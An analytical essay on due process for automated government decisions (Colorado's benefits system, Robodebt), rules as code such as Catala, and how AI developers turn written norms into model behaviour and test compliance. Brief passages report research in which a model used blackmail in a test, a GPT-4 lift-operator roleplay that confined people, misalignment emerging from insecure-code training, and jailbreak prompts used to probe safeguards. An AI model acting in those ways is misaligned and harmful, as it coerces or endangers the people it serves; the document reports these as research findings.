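Under American law, an agency must give a person notice and a hearing when it acts on their particular circumstances. It doesn't owe anyone a hearing when it makes a general rule, but it must usually publish the proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that property owners had a right to be heard about a special tax based on their individual situations. In 1915 it found no such right against an across-the-board tax, because giving everyone a direct voice was impracticable.

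Citron argued that automated systems both decide individual cases and make general rules, but lose the safeguards of each process. They make rules because programmers change a policy when they translate it into code. For example, federal law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might include the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The program would apply a new rule that nobody had published, and an official at a hearing would see only the result.

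She illustrates the problem with a 60-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts people as homeless even during a temporary stay of up to 90 days in someone else's home, but the computer system classifies the woman as not homeless. The woman cannot tell whether a caseworker misunderstood her or the program contains a wrong rule. A hearing about her circumstances could correct the caseworker's mistake, but it might not reveal a wrong rule in the program.

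Citron argues that even a programming mistake can be a rule, because courts look at what an agency does. She cites a case in which an agency had followed a policy statement about 292 times out of 300, and the court held that the agency had in fact adopted a rule. That agency presumably knew about its own policy statement, so the case is only weak support for treating accidents the same way. However, the effect on people who lose their benefits is the same whether or not the agency intended the change.

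### Colorado's benefits system

In September 2004 Colorado introduced the Colorado Benefits Management System, which decided claims for food stamps, welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, according to Citron, who used the state's notes on its corrections. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in the law, and the state took two years to fix it. Another broke Colorado law by stopping food stamps for people with past drug problems. Some mistakes favoured claimants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to students who did not work the required 20 hours a week.

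The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 percent. These rates do not separate coding errors from mistakes caseworkers made while learning the new system, but the notes on corrections are direct evidence that many of the rules were wrong.

Claimants had little chance of finding this out. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid benefits in six months, and many notices gave no reason for the decision. The system kept no audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each result, so caseworkers could not trace errors either. The state had tested the system in a few counties for only 20 days.

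Caseworkers were supposed to review the computer's results before making them final. Citron attributes the failure of this check to "automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. The studies she cites found that people rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. But automation bias cannot fully explain what happened in Colorado, where caseworkers entered fictitious data to work around errors they knew about. They also needed a record they could check and the power to correct the program.

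### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year's fortnights to work out their benefits.

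Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of the year, and earns nothing and claims a benefit for the other 13. Under an invented rule, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Calculation | Income in each fortnight on benefit | Benefit due each fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
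|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$0 | A$500 | A$6,500 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$100 | A$1,300 |

She correctly received A$6,500, but averaging makes it look as if she owes A$5,200. The method would have been right for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author also wrote an expert report on the scheme, points out that students were especially unlikely to earn so evenly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

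In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. It also criticised Scott Morrison, a former prime minister, for failing to investigate averaging properly when he was social services minister. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that a sealed chapter recommended referring several people for prosecution.

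The scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. In September 2025, after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in debts that the government cancelled or refunded.

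Some people won appeals while the scheme was running. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that an administrative tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued. Each ruling helped the person who appealed, but the software kept applying the same calculation to everyone else. This strongly supports Citron's view that individual hearings cannot protect people from a faulty general rule.

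In Colorado, programmers distorted lawful policies, whereas Robodebt's software applied an unlawful method that officials had chosen. The method was not secret either. A summary of the Royal Commission's report on the Robodebt Scheme says that the public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, three years before it ended. An audit trail would have shown the method clearly, but somebody with the power to stop it also had to act.

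### Citron's remedies and their cost

Citron wanted every automated system to keep an audit trail, so that agencies could give people real reasons in their notices. Officials who hold hearings would learn about automation bias and would have to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Independent policy experts would write test cases with known answers, and agencies would run them before launch, during use and whenever a policy changed. Suppliers would publish their source code, except where secrecy was essential, and the public would have a say in the design. She also thought agencies should not automate decisions that call for human discretion.

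An obvious objection to having an expert examine a program is the cost. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government, and an expert examination would seldom pass this test in a single case. Citron answers that a court should also count the benefit to later claimants, because a correction to the code can be applied to their cases at almost no extra cost. Suppose an expert costs $50,000 and the claimant stands to lose $3,000. If the same fault would cost 1,000 people $3,000 each, finding it is worth $3 million. The court cannot know beforehand whether such a fault exists, but even a 2 percent chance of finding one would be worth $60,000, which is more than the expert's fee.

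Published code would not help most claimants directly. A systems analyst told Citron that the Colorado system's code would have been slow and expensive to decipher even if the state had released it. A legal aid group or a university could still study such code once on behalf of all claimants. Testing is cheaper and can reveal a fault without anyone reading the code. Running the student's case above as a test would have exposed Robodebt's error immediately, provided the testers worked out the expected answer from the law and not from the officials' method.

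Other scholars have concluded that fair hearings are not enough. In the 1970s, Jerry Mashaw, a Yale scholar of administrative law, called for a "quality assurance system" in government agencies, according to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Waldman (2019), in *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, argues that companies will bend procedures such as audits and checklists to serve their own interests. He wants independent testers to examine the systems themselves, and says that nobody should use one that fails. This is a good reason to keep testing out of the supplier's hands, but notice and appeals are still necessary, because a system that is right 99 percent of the time makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 cases, and the people affected need a way to correct them.

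### A model with no list of rules

Some agencies are now trying AI for these decisions. According to Ho, one American state agency claimed that its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules and cleared a large backlog in a month. Clearing a backlog quickly does not show that the decisions were right. If nobody wrote the rules that the system learned, the agency also has no rules to publish for comment.

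Agencies often know little about the systems they buy. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger 2019) describes a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested records on six predictive programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could supply both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat the design of such systems as policymaking rather than as a purchase. They propose "contestable design", which would expose the value judgments in a system and keep people involved as it changes.

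Citron's remedies would need some adjustment for a trained model.

| Remedy | For a coded system | For a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | State the facts and the rule behind the decision | State the facts supplied, the policy, and that a model took part |
| Record | List every rule applied | Keep the input, the system prompt, the output and the exact version of the model |
| Training for officials | Warn that the code may contain wrong rules | Warn also that a fluent explanation may be wrong |
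| Testing | Run each case once | Run each case several times, and run them all again after retraining |
| Public access | Publish the source code | Publish the model specification and the test results |

The record is the hardest to replace. An agency cannot print the rules that a model applied, and the model's own account of its reasons may be unreliable. But with a good record, an expert can repeat the decision with one fact changed. Suppose a model refuses to classify Citron's claimant as homeless in 80 out of 100 runs, but in only 5 out of 100 when the expert changes the two weeks with her sister to two weeks in a shelter. This is good evidence that the stay with her sister affected the result, although in law it should not have. The test is possible only if somebody has kept the same version of the model. An agency that rents a hosted model would have to secure this in its contract.

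Corrections to a model are also less certain. Citron's argument about cost depends on every later claimant benefiting for free once programmers have fixed a fault. But retraining a model can change its other answers, so the agency has to pay to test it again each time. The testing is still likely to be worthwhile for a system that decides many thousands of claims.

Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, see a possible advantage in systems that learn. Human judgment moves to the design stage, where the people affected may not see it, but designers must define precisely what the system should optimise, and the public could then debate that goal. This works better for a system with one numerical target, such as predicting fraud, than for a language model trained on many separate examples and ratings.

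Claimants need a decision-maker that can respond to unforeseen reasons, but they also need an official who is responsible for the decision. Language models can meet the first need, which may tempt agencies to ignore Citron's advice about discretion. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argue that automation can undermine the expertise and flexibility that justify giving agencies power. They would let agencies adopt tools that strengthen these qualities. A model might do this by finding missing documents for a caseworker, but probably not by replacing the caseworker.

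### Users of commercial AI services

American due process binds governments, not private companies. A state agency that uses a commercial model to decide benefits still owes claimants a fair procedure, but an AI company does not owe one to a customer whose account it suspends. That customer has to rely on the contract, other laws or what the company chooses to offer. Companies can therefore use Citron's work as a guide to good design, but their customers cannot claim legal rights from it.

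Legislatures can require companies to provide similar protections, but those laws may not last. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece that supports such protections, reports that Colorado passed a law guaranteeing notice, explanation and human review of automated decisions in certain sectors. In April 2026 the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the law, and within weeks, before any court had ruled, the state cut it back.

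Some AI services already provide parts of what Citron asked for. OpenAI lets adults whom ChatGPT has misclassified as minors prove their age, which corrects the mistake about that person but does not let them challenge how the system estimates age. Federal agencies must ask suppliers of language models for a way to report answers that violate the government's principles, but being able to report an answer does not guarantee the user a reply. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 were hidden, so users had no notice of them and could not contest them.

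How much procedure a company should offer depends on what the user loses. If a chatbot refuses a question, the user can usually rephrase it or look elsewhere, so a clear notice and a button for reporting mistakes may be enough. A suspension can cut a person off from saved work and from a tool they need for their job, so the company should give a specific reason, a prompt appeal to a human reviewer, and access to the saved work in the meantime unless that would be dangerous.

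Appeals can also improve the system if the company learns from them. Citron observed that officials would probably correct the American "No Fly" list if it let a terrorist through, but not if it stopped a four-year-old boy, which once happened. An AI company that fixes jailbreaks sooner than mistaken refusals has a similar bias. It could counter this by adding every successful appeal to its test cases, so that the next version of the model has to handle those cases correctly.

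## Turning law into code and norms into model behaviour

In Colorado, programmers changed the law on food stamps while translating it into software, and claimants could not see the translation. "Rules as code" is the practice of publishing legislation in a form that computers can execute, so that lawyers, claimants and other agencies can inspect and use the same version. AI developers do something similar when they write norms in ordinary language and train a model to follow them. In both cases, somebody has to turn a text into behaviour even though the meaning of some of its words is unsettled.

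### Published code and private code

Agencies have applied the law with software for decades, but they have mostly kept it private. Researchers who reverse-engineered the calculation of French income tax found that the tax authority was still using a system from 1990, with 80,000 lines of code in a language of its own and another 6,000 in C (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, *Catala*, 2021). Only the few experts who maintained the system could audit it.

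Private translations of law into code can go badly wrong. The French military's payroll system has to handle 174 bonuses and supplements. The state tried three times to modernise it, using contractors who had little connection to the military's rules, and then had to scrap it. Some military spouses received a paycheque of 3 cents, and others learned years later that they owed the state enormous sums. In the United States, nearly a million people received the wrong Covid relief payment, or none, because the tax service had implemented the government's decree incorrectly.

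Rules as code means more than putting such software online. Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, contrasts the routine software engineering done by tax authorities with M++, a language for describing the French tax code. Programs in M++ mirror the structure of the tax law, and the language is well suited to mathematical proofs that a program is correct.

COHUBICOL, Hildebrandt's research project on computational law, groups projects that turn law into code into stages, according to how far they go. The first stage adds labels that help computers process legal documents. The next uses software to check the logic of rules, or has drafters write the code alongside the legal text. The last uses special languages for laws that are digital from the start. Merigoux and his co-authors propose to code only areas such as tax, family benefits, pensions and fines, where a statute describes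 a calculation and officials seldom need to use judgement.

### How Catala follows a statute

Merigoux and colleagues worked with lawyers to design Catala, a programming language for translating statutes into code. Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts profit from the sale of a home. The first paragraph exempts the profit if the seller owned the home and used it as a principal residence for at least two of the five years before the sale. Later paragraphs limit the exemption and then change the limit. The table shows some results for an invented profit of $300,000.

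| Who sells the home | What decides the result | Taxable profit |
|---|---|---|
| A single owner who has lived there for ten years | The general limit of $250,000 | $50,000 |
| A married couple who have both lived there for ten years | A limit of $500,000 for couples who file jointly | $0 |
| The same couple, but one spouse moved in six months ago | The spouses' separate limits, $250,000 and $0, added together | $50,000 |
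| A single owner who used the exemption for another home a year ago | A bar on using the exemption twice within two years | $300,000 |
| A widow who sells a year after her husband's death | The couple's limit, if they qualified for it just before he died | $0 |

Someone who stopped reading after the first paragraph would get three of the five cases wrong.

Legislators often state the general case first and the exceptions later. Programmers tend to list the most specific cases first and end with one that catches everything else. If a programmer rearranges a statute to fit that order, a lawyer cannot compare the code with the law paragraph by paragraph. Catala keeps the statute's order by using "default logic", in which each rule has a condition, a conclusion and a set of exceptions. The conclusion holds if the condition is met and no exception applies. If several rules apply at once, a ranking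 determines which one prevails. The programmer can therefore write the couples' limit as an exception to the general limit, as Congress did.

Before coding the rules, the programmer has to list the facts implicit in the statute, such as the periods in which each spouse lived in the home. Catala measures time in days, so the programmer also has to decide whether "two years" is always 730 days or is 731 when the period includes 29 February. That choice could determine whether a seller who lived in the home for separate periods totalling 730 days gets the exemption.

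Merigoux and colleagues proved mathematically that the core steps of converting Catala into executable code are correct. The proof does not cover the step from the statute to Catala, where a programmer can still misread the law. That step depends on lawyers checking the code, so the designers chose plain keywords over the compact notation that programmers prefer. When the team coded French family benefits, it found a bug in the official software. A single bug doesn't show how much more reliable Catala is, but it illustrates the value of translating the rules a second time, which gives an agency something to compare its own version with.

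### Fifty-two programs for a speed limit

In "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", an experiment they presented at Stanford in April 2013, Woodrow Hartzog, Greg Conti and two colleagues tested how easily programmers could turn a speed limit into code. They gave 52 programmers the same record of a car's speed during a commute, along with the speed limits. Each programmer wrote a program to count the violations and issue tickets. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the number of tickets varied among the programs, although the speeds and limits were exact.

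The researchers blamed the assumptions the programmers had to make, some of which concerned questions traffic law had never needed to answer. A police officer with a speed gun takes occasional readings, while a sensor produces a continuous stream. The programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or whether a run of them counted as one, according to *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They also had to choose between punishing every breach and tolerating small ones.

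The same driving can lead to very different numbers of tickets, depending on how a program defines and counts violations. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second and records a driver speeding for three separate stretches of 40, 10 and 100 seconds. She exceeds the limit by more than 5 miles per hour only in the last stretch. A program that penalizes every reading above the limit issues 150 tickets. A program that counts each stretch once issues three, and one that also allows a margin of 5 miles per hour issues one.

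The researchers asked the programmers afterwards whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who said she would if she could build in an exception for herself.

Hartzog and Conti's team concluded that governments should be wary of letting contractors code the law, because small details make a large difference and someone with the authority to make rules should decide them. However, the experiment measured how much programmers differ when each works alone. They would presumably differ less if they had to follow a common specification that settled these details, and rules as code would make that specification public. Private companies already make many of these choices. Harry Surden, who moderated the discussion, pointed out that the tax program TurboTax contains many legal judgements, and that the US tax service accepts them more or less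 without question.

### Whether coding a law makes new law

H. L. A. Hart gave the classic example of an unsettled legal word. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. The main objection to rules as code builds on such cases. A program has to produce a result for every input, so the person who writes it has to settle questions that the legislature left open. Settling them makes new law, possibly without a vote or any public debate.

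A program can leave some questions to a person. The Catala version of section 121 takes as input the periods when the seller used the home as a principal residence. Somebody still has to decide whether a flat where the seller slept three nights a week counts, and the program calculates what follows. This leaves room for judgement, but Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, worries that people may have to describe their situation in terms that do not fit it.

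People also make law in this sense without software. A park keeper who turns away a skater decides what "vehicle" means in one case, while a program applies the same answer to everybody from its first day. The objection is therefore strong when a contractor settles the question in private, and much weaker when a legislature votes on the code or an agency publishes it for comment.

Hildebrandt's further objection would apply even if the legislature wrote the code. Normally a legislature enacts a law, officials apply it, and courts have the last word on what it means. In what she calls code-driven law, all of this happens when somebody writes the code, because a computer can't run a rule until its meaning is fixed. The people writing the code can add conditions only for situations they foresee. Written law copes with new situations through terms such as "reasonable" and "good faith", whose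 meaning people can dispute in court. Hildebrandt regards this ambiguity as a strength. She does not think machine learning removes the problem, because a system that has learned to detect benefit fraud still stops payments at a threshold that somebody chose in advance.

Supporters reply that drafting in code exposes ambiguity early. Merigoux and colleagues found that coding a statute led to useful exchanges between lawyers and programmers, who came to understand better what the legislature had intended. If drafters wrote the code alongside the bill, they would notice that it didn't say how many days make two years while they could still fix it. This answers complaints about careless drafting, but not Hildebrandt's objection. Some of the hardest cases involve things that did not exist when the legislature voted, such as electric scooters, so careful drafting would not reveal them. Even a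 legislature that foresaw a hard case might prefer to leave it to a court.

The two sides are right about different laws. Nobody benefits from uncertainty about a $250,000 limit, whereas a list of every act that counts as unreasonable would soon be out of date. Hildebrandt also accepts that people can challenge a program's decisions in court as long as the system remains under the rule of law. A government can help ensure this by giving the written text priority over the code, but The DAO's terms gave priority to the code.

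### Ambiguous norms for AI models

AI developers can write norms that no programmer could turn into code. In its early work on "constitutional AI", Anthropic had a model prefer the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give. One copy of the model uses such principles to criticise answers and choose between pairs of them, and the developer trains the model on the results. What the model learns therefore depends on how that copy interprets the principles.

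*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) points out that legal systems have ways of limiting disagreement about ambiguous rules. Agencies clarify vague statutes, courts follow earlier rulings, and higher courts correct lower ones. The paper finds no equivalent in constitutional AI. In one example, GPT-4 played a robot lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people or let them come to harm. During an imaginary epidemic, it shut a couple in the lift to keep them safe, then later released them on the grounds that further confinement might do more harm than good.

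The researchers measured the disagreement by adapting 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and asking five open-weight models whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Such disagreement occurred in more than 85 percent of conversations for two principles, one about equal treatment and one about desiring only humanity's benefit.

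These figures sound worse than they are, because a conversation counts as a disagreement if even one model differs from the others. If each of the five models independently gave the less common verdict 13 percent of the time, they would disagree in about half of the conversations. The researchers also changed the principles. Anthropic's version asked which of two answers most supported freedom and equality, while theirs required every answer to support them. Reasonable judges could differ about whether a soup recipe, for example, breaks that rule. Anthropic published a new constitution in 2026, so the results do not describe its current one.

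He and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to tell the models how to interpret a principle, such as narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed principles, the models' disagreement was at or near its highest without such an instruction. But an instruction that helped with one principle did not always help with another.

They also had a small model rewrite principles to reduce disagreement. A larger model then judged conversations under 12 different methods of interpretation, most of them adapted from rules that courts use. The researchers measured the disagreement by its entropy:

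D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of the 12 methods that lead to verdict y. With two possible verdicts, D is 0 if all the methods agree and 1 if they split evenly. If one method differs from the other 11, D is about 0.41.

| Original principle | Rewritten principle | Average D before | Average D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
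| Respect everyone's privacy, independence and property rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the first rewrite replaces a duty to oppose torture with a duty not to endorse it. On a literal reading, the soup recipe fails the original principle and easily meets the new one, which probably explains part of the improvement. Critics of rules as code describe the same problem of making a rule more consistent by changing it. He and colleagues accept that a more consistent rule may no longer mean what its author intended, so a developer would have to approve each rewrite as an amendment.

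### Criminal law as a constitution

A developer could also take its norms from existing law. Kolt and colleagues favour this partly because democratic legislatures make laws in public and are accountable for them, whereas companies write their own specifications with little public input.

In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) had models revise their answers using articles of the French penal code on discrimination, breach of confidence, violence, fraud and the abuse of vulnerable people. They used 1,000 prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had sorted by these subjects. Each model answered a prompt, received the relevant articles, criticised its own answer for possible violations and rewrote it. For comparison, the researchers put the same models through four rounds of criticism and revision with Anthropic's principles. They did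 not train the models, so the law influenced the answers only through the prompt.

The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5, acting as the judge, considered harmful.

| Model | First answer | After revision with Anthropic's principles | After revision with the penal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 percent | 14.5 percent | 3.6 percent |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6 percent | 29.5 percent | 21.8 percent |
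| Qwen 30B | 57.3 percent | 14.9 percent | 5.0 percent |

The penal code did better with every model and took less than half the time, but it is hard to know how much of this to credit to the law. The method matched the articles to the subject of each prompt, while constitutional AI picks its principles at random. The penal code version also instructed the model to remove anything that could encourage harm, even in fiction. Delage and colleagues think success depended mainly on identifying the harmful content correctly, and they leave open whether the names of the offences would have worked as well as the full articles. Because the prompts were adversarial, the results do not show how often the method would spoil a good answer to a harmless question, such as a novelist's request for a scene about a fraud.

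Criminal law fits chatbots imperfectly. The article on confidentiality applies to people who learn a secret through their work, and violations are punishable by a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. A model can use the article as a description of harm, but the penalty has no effect on the model. The researchers also set aside prompts that fell outside their five subjects, including some about false historical events. For this reason, Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with the law as a lower bound, to which developers would add other norms. They also ask which country's law a model should follow if its developer, its servers, its user and the people it affects are in different places.

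### What training regains and what it loses

A trained model can apply some of the judgement that is lost when a rule is written as code. A program that bans anything with a motor from Hart's park would turn away someone in an electric wheelchair unless its author had thought of wheelchairs, whereas a language model could probably distinguish a wheelchair from a motorbike. Hildebrandt's complaint that code cannot adapt to new situations therefore has less force against a trained model. But her point about courts still applies, because a model's interpretation of "vehicle" is not binding on anyone, and the same model could interpret the word differently the next day.

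Training a model to follow norms, unlike writing law as code, does not produce a fixed translation that people can check. A lawyer can compare each part of the Catala version of section 121 with the paragraph it translates, but cannot match parts of a model's weights to the norms it was trained on.

Developers may be able to keep some of both by using a model to write the code. In *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026), language models translated regulations into programs and revised each draft for up to ten rounds. In one test case, a South Korean agency gave facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 and disclosed this only in October 2021. A language model that reasoned in ordinary prose concluded that the agency had complied because it had disclosed the arrangement. The program also checked whether people could have looked up the information at any time, and found a violation.

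On European and South Korean regulations, the method scored 3.1 to 12.3 points higher than competing methods on a 100-point measure of accuracy. On two sets of American rules, the gain was less than 1.5 points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that language models still make mistakes when they translate law into formal rules. A lawyer can read and correct the resulting program before anyone relies on it, but a model still has to answer the program's factual questions.

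## Is regulation by training more opaque than regulation by code?

A trained model looks opaque compared with a Catala program, which a lawyer can check against the statute. But Catala is unusually transparent for code, because its designers wanted lawyers to read it, while most companies keep their programs secret.

"Opaque" can also mean several things. Suppose the health chatbot refuses to tell a parent how much ibuprofen to give a child. The parent may want to know:

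- what the rule is
- whether it will apply to the next question
- why it applied to this one
- who is responsible for it.

Grimmelmann divides transparency into predictability, which lets people keep within the rules, and accountability, which lets them see who made the rules. Law usually offers both, because judges have to explain their decisions and name the source of the rule they apply. A system can also have one without the other. Prices and social norms, for example, are predictable, but often nobody in particular is responsible for them.

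### Where opacity comes from

In a 2016 article on machine learning, which DataEthics.eu summarises, the American researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies and governments may keep an algorithm secret. Most people lack the technical skill to read one. A machine-learning system can also be so complex that even an expert with full access cannot follow how it gets from input to result.

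Disclosure ends secrecy, and an expert can read code for people who can't. Neither remedy does much about complexity, because even experts cannot identify a norm by reading a model's weights.

### How opaque code already was

Grimmelmann points out that ordinary software can hide systematic discrimination, because each user sees only their own result. He also cites research showing that working out a general rule from its results alone is often infeasible.

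Very simple rules can be an exception, because an outsider can work them out from their results. Zittrain's *Intellectual Debt* recounts how the biologist Michael Eisen found an unremarkable book about flies on Amazon in 2011 for more than $1.7 million. He watched the price rise for several days and worked out the formulas two sellers were using, though neither had published one. One seller always charged 99.83 percent of the other's price, and the other always charged 127.059 percent of the first's, so both prices rose by about 27 percent each round.

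Other programs are harder to work out. When a web page fails to load, the user may see only a "not found" error. The user may have mistyped the address, the connection may have failed at any of several points, or somebody may have removed the page. Different people are responsible in each case. Users may not even suspect that somebody made a decision, as with the media players that could not save recordings.

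Deep Blue is an extreme case of the problem, because its programmers could not explain its moves. To choose one chess move, it made millions of smaller decisions, and any of them might have changed the result. A person could repeat the calculation by hand and still learn little about why it chose that move. Grimmelmann compares this to studying a philosopher's brain scan in order to learn philosophy.

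Deep Blue shows that code can be as hard to understand as a trained model, but it does not show that code usually is, and it did not regulate anyone. Programs that regulate people often apply a rule that their programmers could explain in a sentence, such as AOL's limit of 23 people in a chat room.

Programs can also become harder to understand as they age, because repeated quick changes build up complexity that engineers call "technical debt". In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland made a routine change to its payment software, and millions of customers could not withdraw money or pay bills. One man spent a weekend in jail because he could not post bail. The bank needed days to work out what had gone wrong.

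### Relying on what works unexplained

Training is arguably more opaque than code because no text in the model states the rule. Developers have to test their own models to find out what they will do. Small changes in training can also affect unrelated behavior, as when training on insecure code led models to give malicious advice on other subjects.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* is another example. Researchers wanted to stop a model from using blackmail in a test. Training it on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced the blackmail but did not improve the model's results on separate alignment tests. Fiction about AIs behaving admirably did improve its alignment, even though it was unlike the test. Someone who read both sets of training material beforehand would probably have expected the prompts to be more useful.

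Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for the gap between knowing that something works and knowing why. His main comparison is with medicines. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but scientists didn't explain how it works until 1995. According to its leaflet, modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, works by an unknown mechanism. Zittrain thinks this debt is often worth taking on, but he gives three reasons to worry when machine learning spreads it to every field.

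People who don't know why a system works cannot predict how it will handle unusual cases. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat in ways people couldn't notice, and Google's image classifier identified it as guacamole. Systems also affect one another, and the interactions among thousands of trained models would be much harder to trace than those between the two booksellers' formulas. Companies may also be satisfied with answers that nobody can explain, and they hold the data that academics would need to look for an explanation.

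Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) argues that when an office puts a language model into an administrative process, the model replaces steps that somebody could have checked.

Intellectual debt is more serious for rules than the comparison with medicines suggests. A patient mainly needs a drug to work, and a trial can show that it does. A person refused by a system also needs to know the reason, because it is hard to object to a decision without one, and a high success rate does not explain why the system refused them.

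Trained models are also arguably more open than code. The parent could read a specification in plain English, whereas most parents could not understand source code. The parent could also ask the chatbot why it refused, and a researcher could send it thousands of test questions. Users of 1990s web filters could not even read the lists of blocked sites. On this view, training makes regulation more complex but reduces the technical skill needed to understand it, and may also reduce secrecy. Whether it does depends on what developers publish and how closely their models follow it.

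### Reading the rule

OpenAI publishes a detailed specification called the Model Spec, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Anyone can read and criticise these documents. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the spec is partly a target and does not claim that the company's models already behave that way. Readers can therefore learn how the company wants its models to behave, but not necessarily how they do behave.

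The text may also leave much unspecified. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that clear rules offer "more up-front transparency and predictability" and make violations easier to identify. Anthropic still chose to rely mainly on the model's judgement, so readers have fewer definite rules to hold the company to.

Other texts also influence the model, including system prompts, instructions to raters and the training data. Developers disclose much less about most of these. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they made public. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models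 and what effects the models have.

Part of the fall may be due to the researchers changing many of the index's indicators and adding companies. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

A company can be open about its rules but disclose little about its model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave OpenAI and five other companies no points for basic information about the model itself. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic for publishing both its specifications and its system prompts, yet the company was only in the middle group of Wan and colleagues' index, where the average score was 36.

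So the parent can find out more about what some AI developers intend than about what the makers of most commercial software intend. But published code is still much better for finding out what rule the machine applies, because the machine runs the same text that people read.

### Predicting how it will apply

A specification helps people predict a model's behaviour only if the model follows it. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed that, at a minimum, a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own rules when a model from the same developer is the judge. They wrote 2,360 prompts, 20 for each rule in documents from three developers. Anthropic's models complied 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent.

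The researchers deliberately included difficult prompts, so ordinary users would probably see fewer failures. The comparison is also unfair to Google, because the researchers used the 2022 rules for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot. Some apparent failures were faults in the rules. OpenAI's specification called for a disclaimer and generic advice in an emergency, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the instructions could have saved a life.

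OpenAI has since published its own test, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which uses 596 prompts to cover 225 points in the Model Spec. One prompt tests whether the model answers with only a single haiku, as the developer instructed, when the user asks for three.

| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 percent |
| o3 | 80 percent |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82 percent |
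| GPT-5 Thinking | 89 percent |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84 percent |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87 percent |

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since they did not weight the prompts by importance or frequency. The prompts describe simple everyday situations and are not designed to trick the model. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own, and ranked first. Even so, the newer models failed on more than one prompt in ten.

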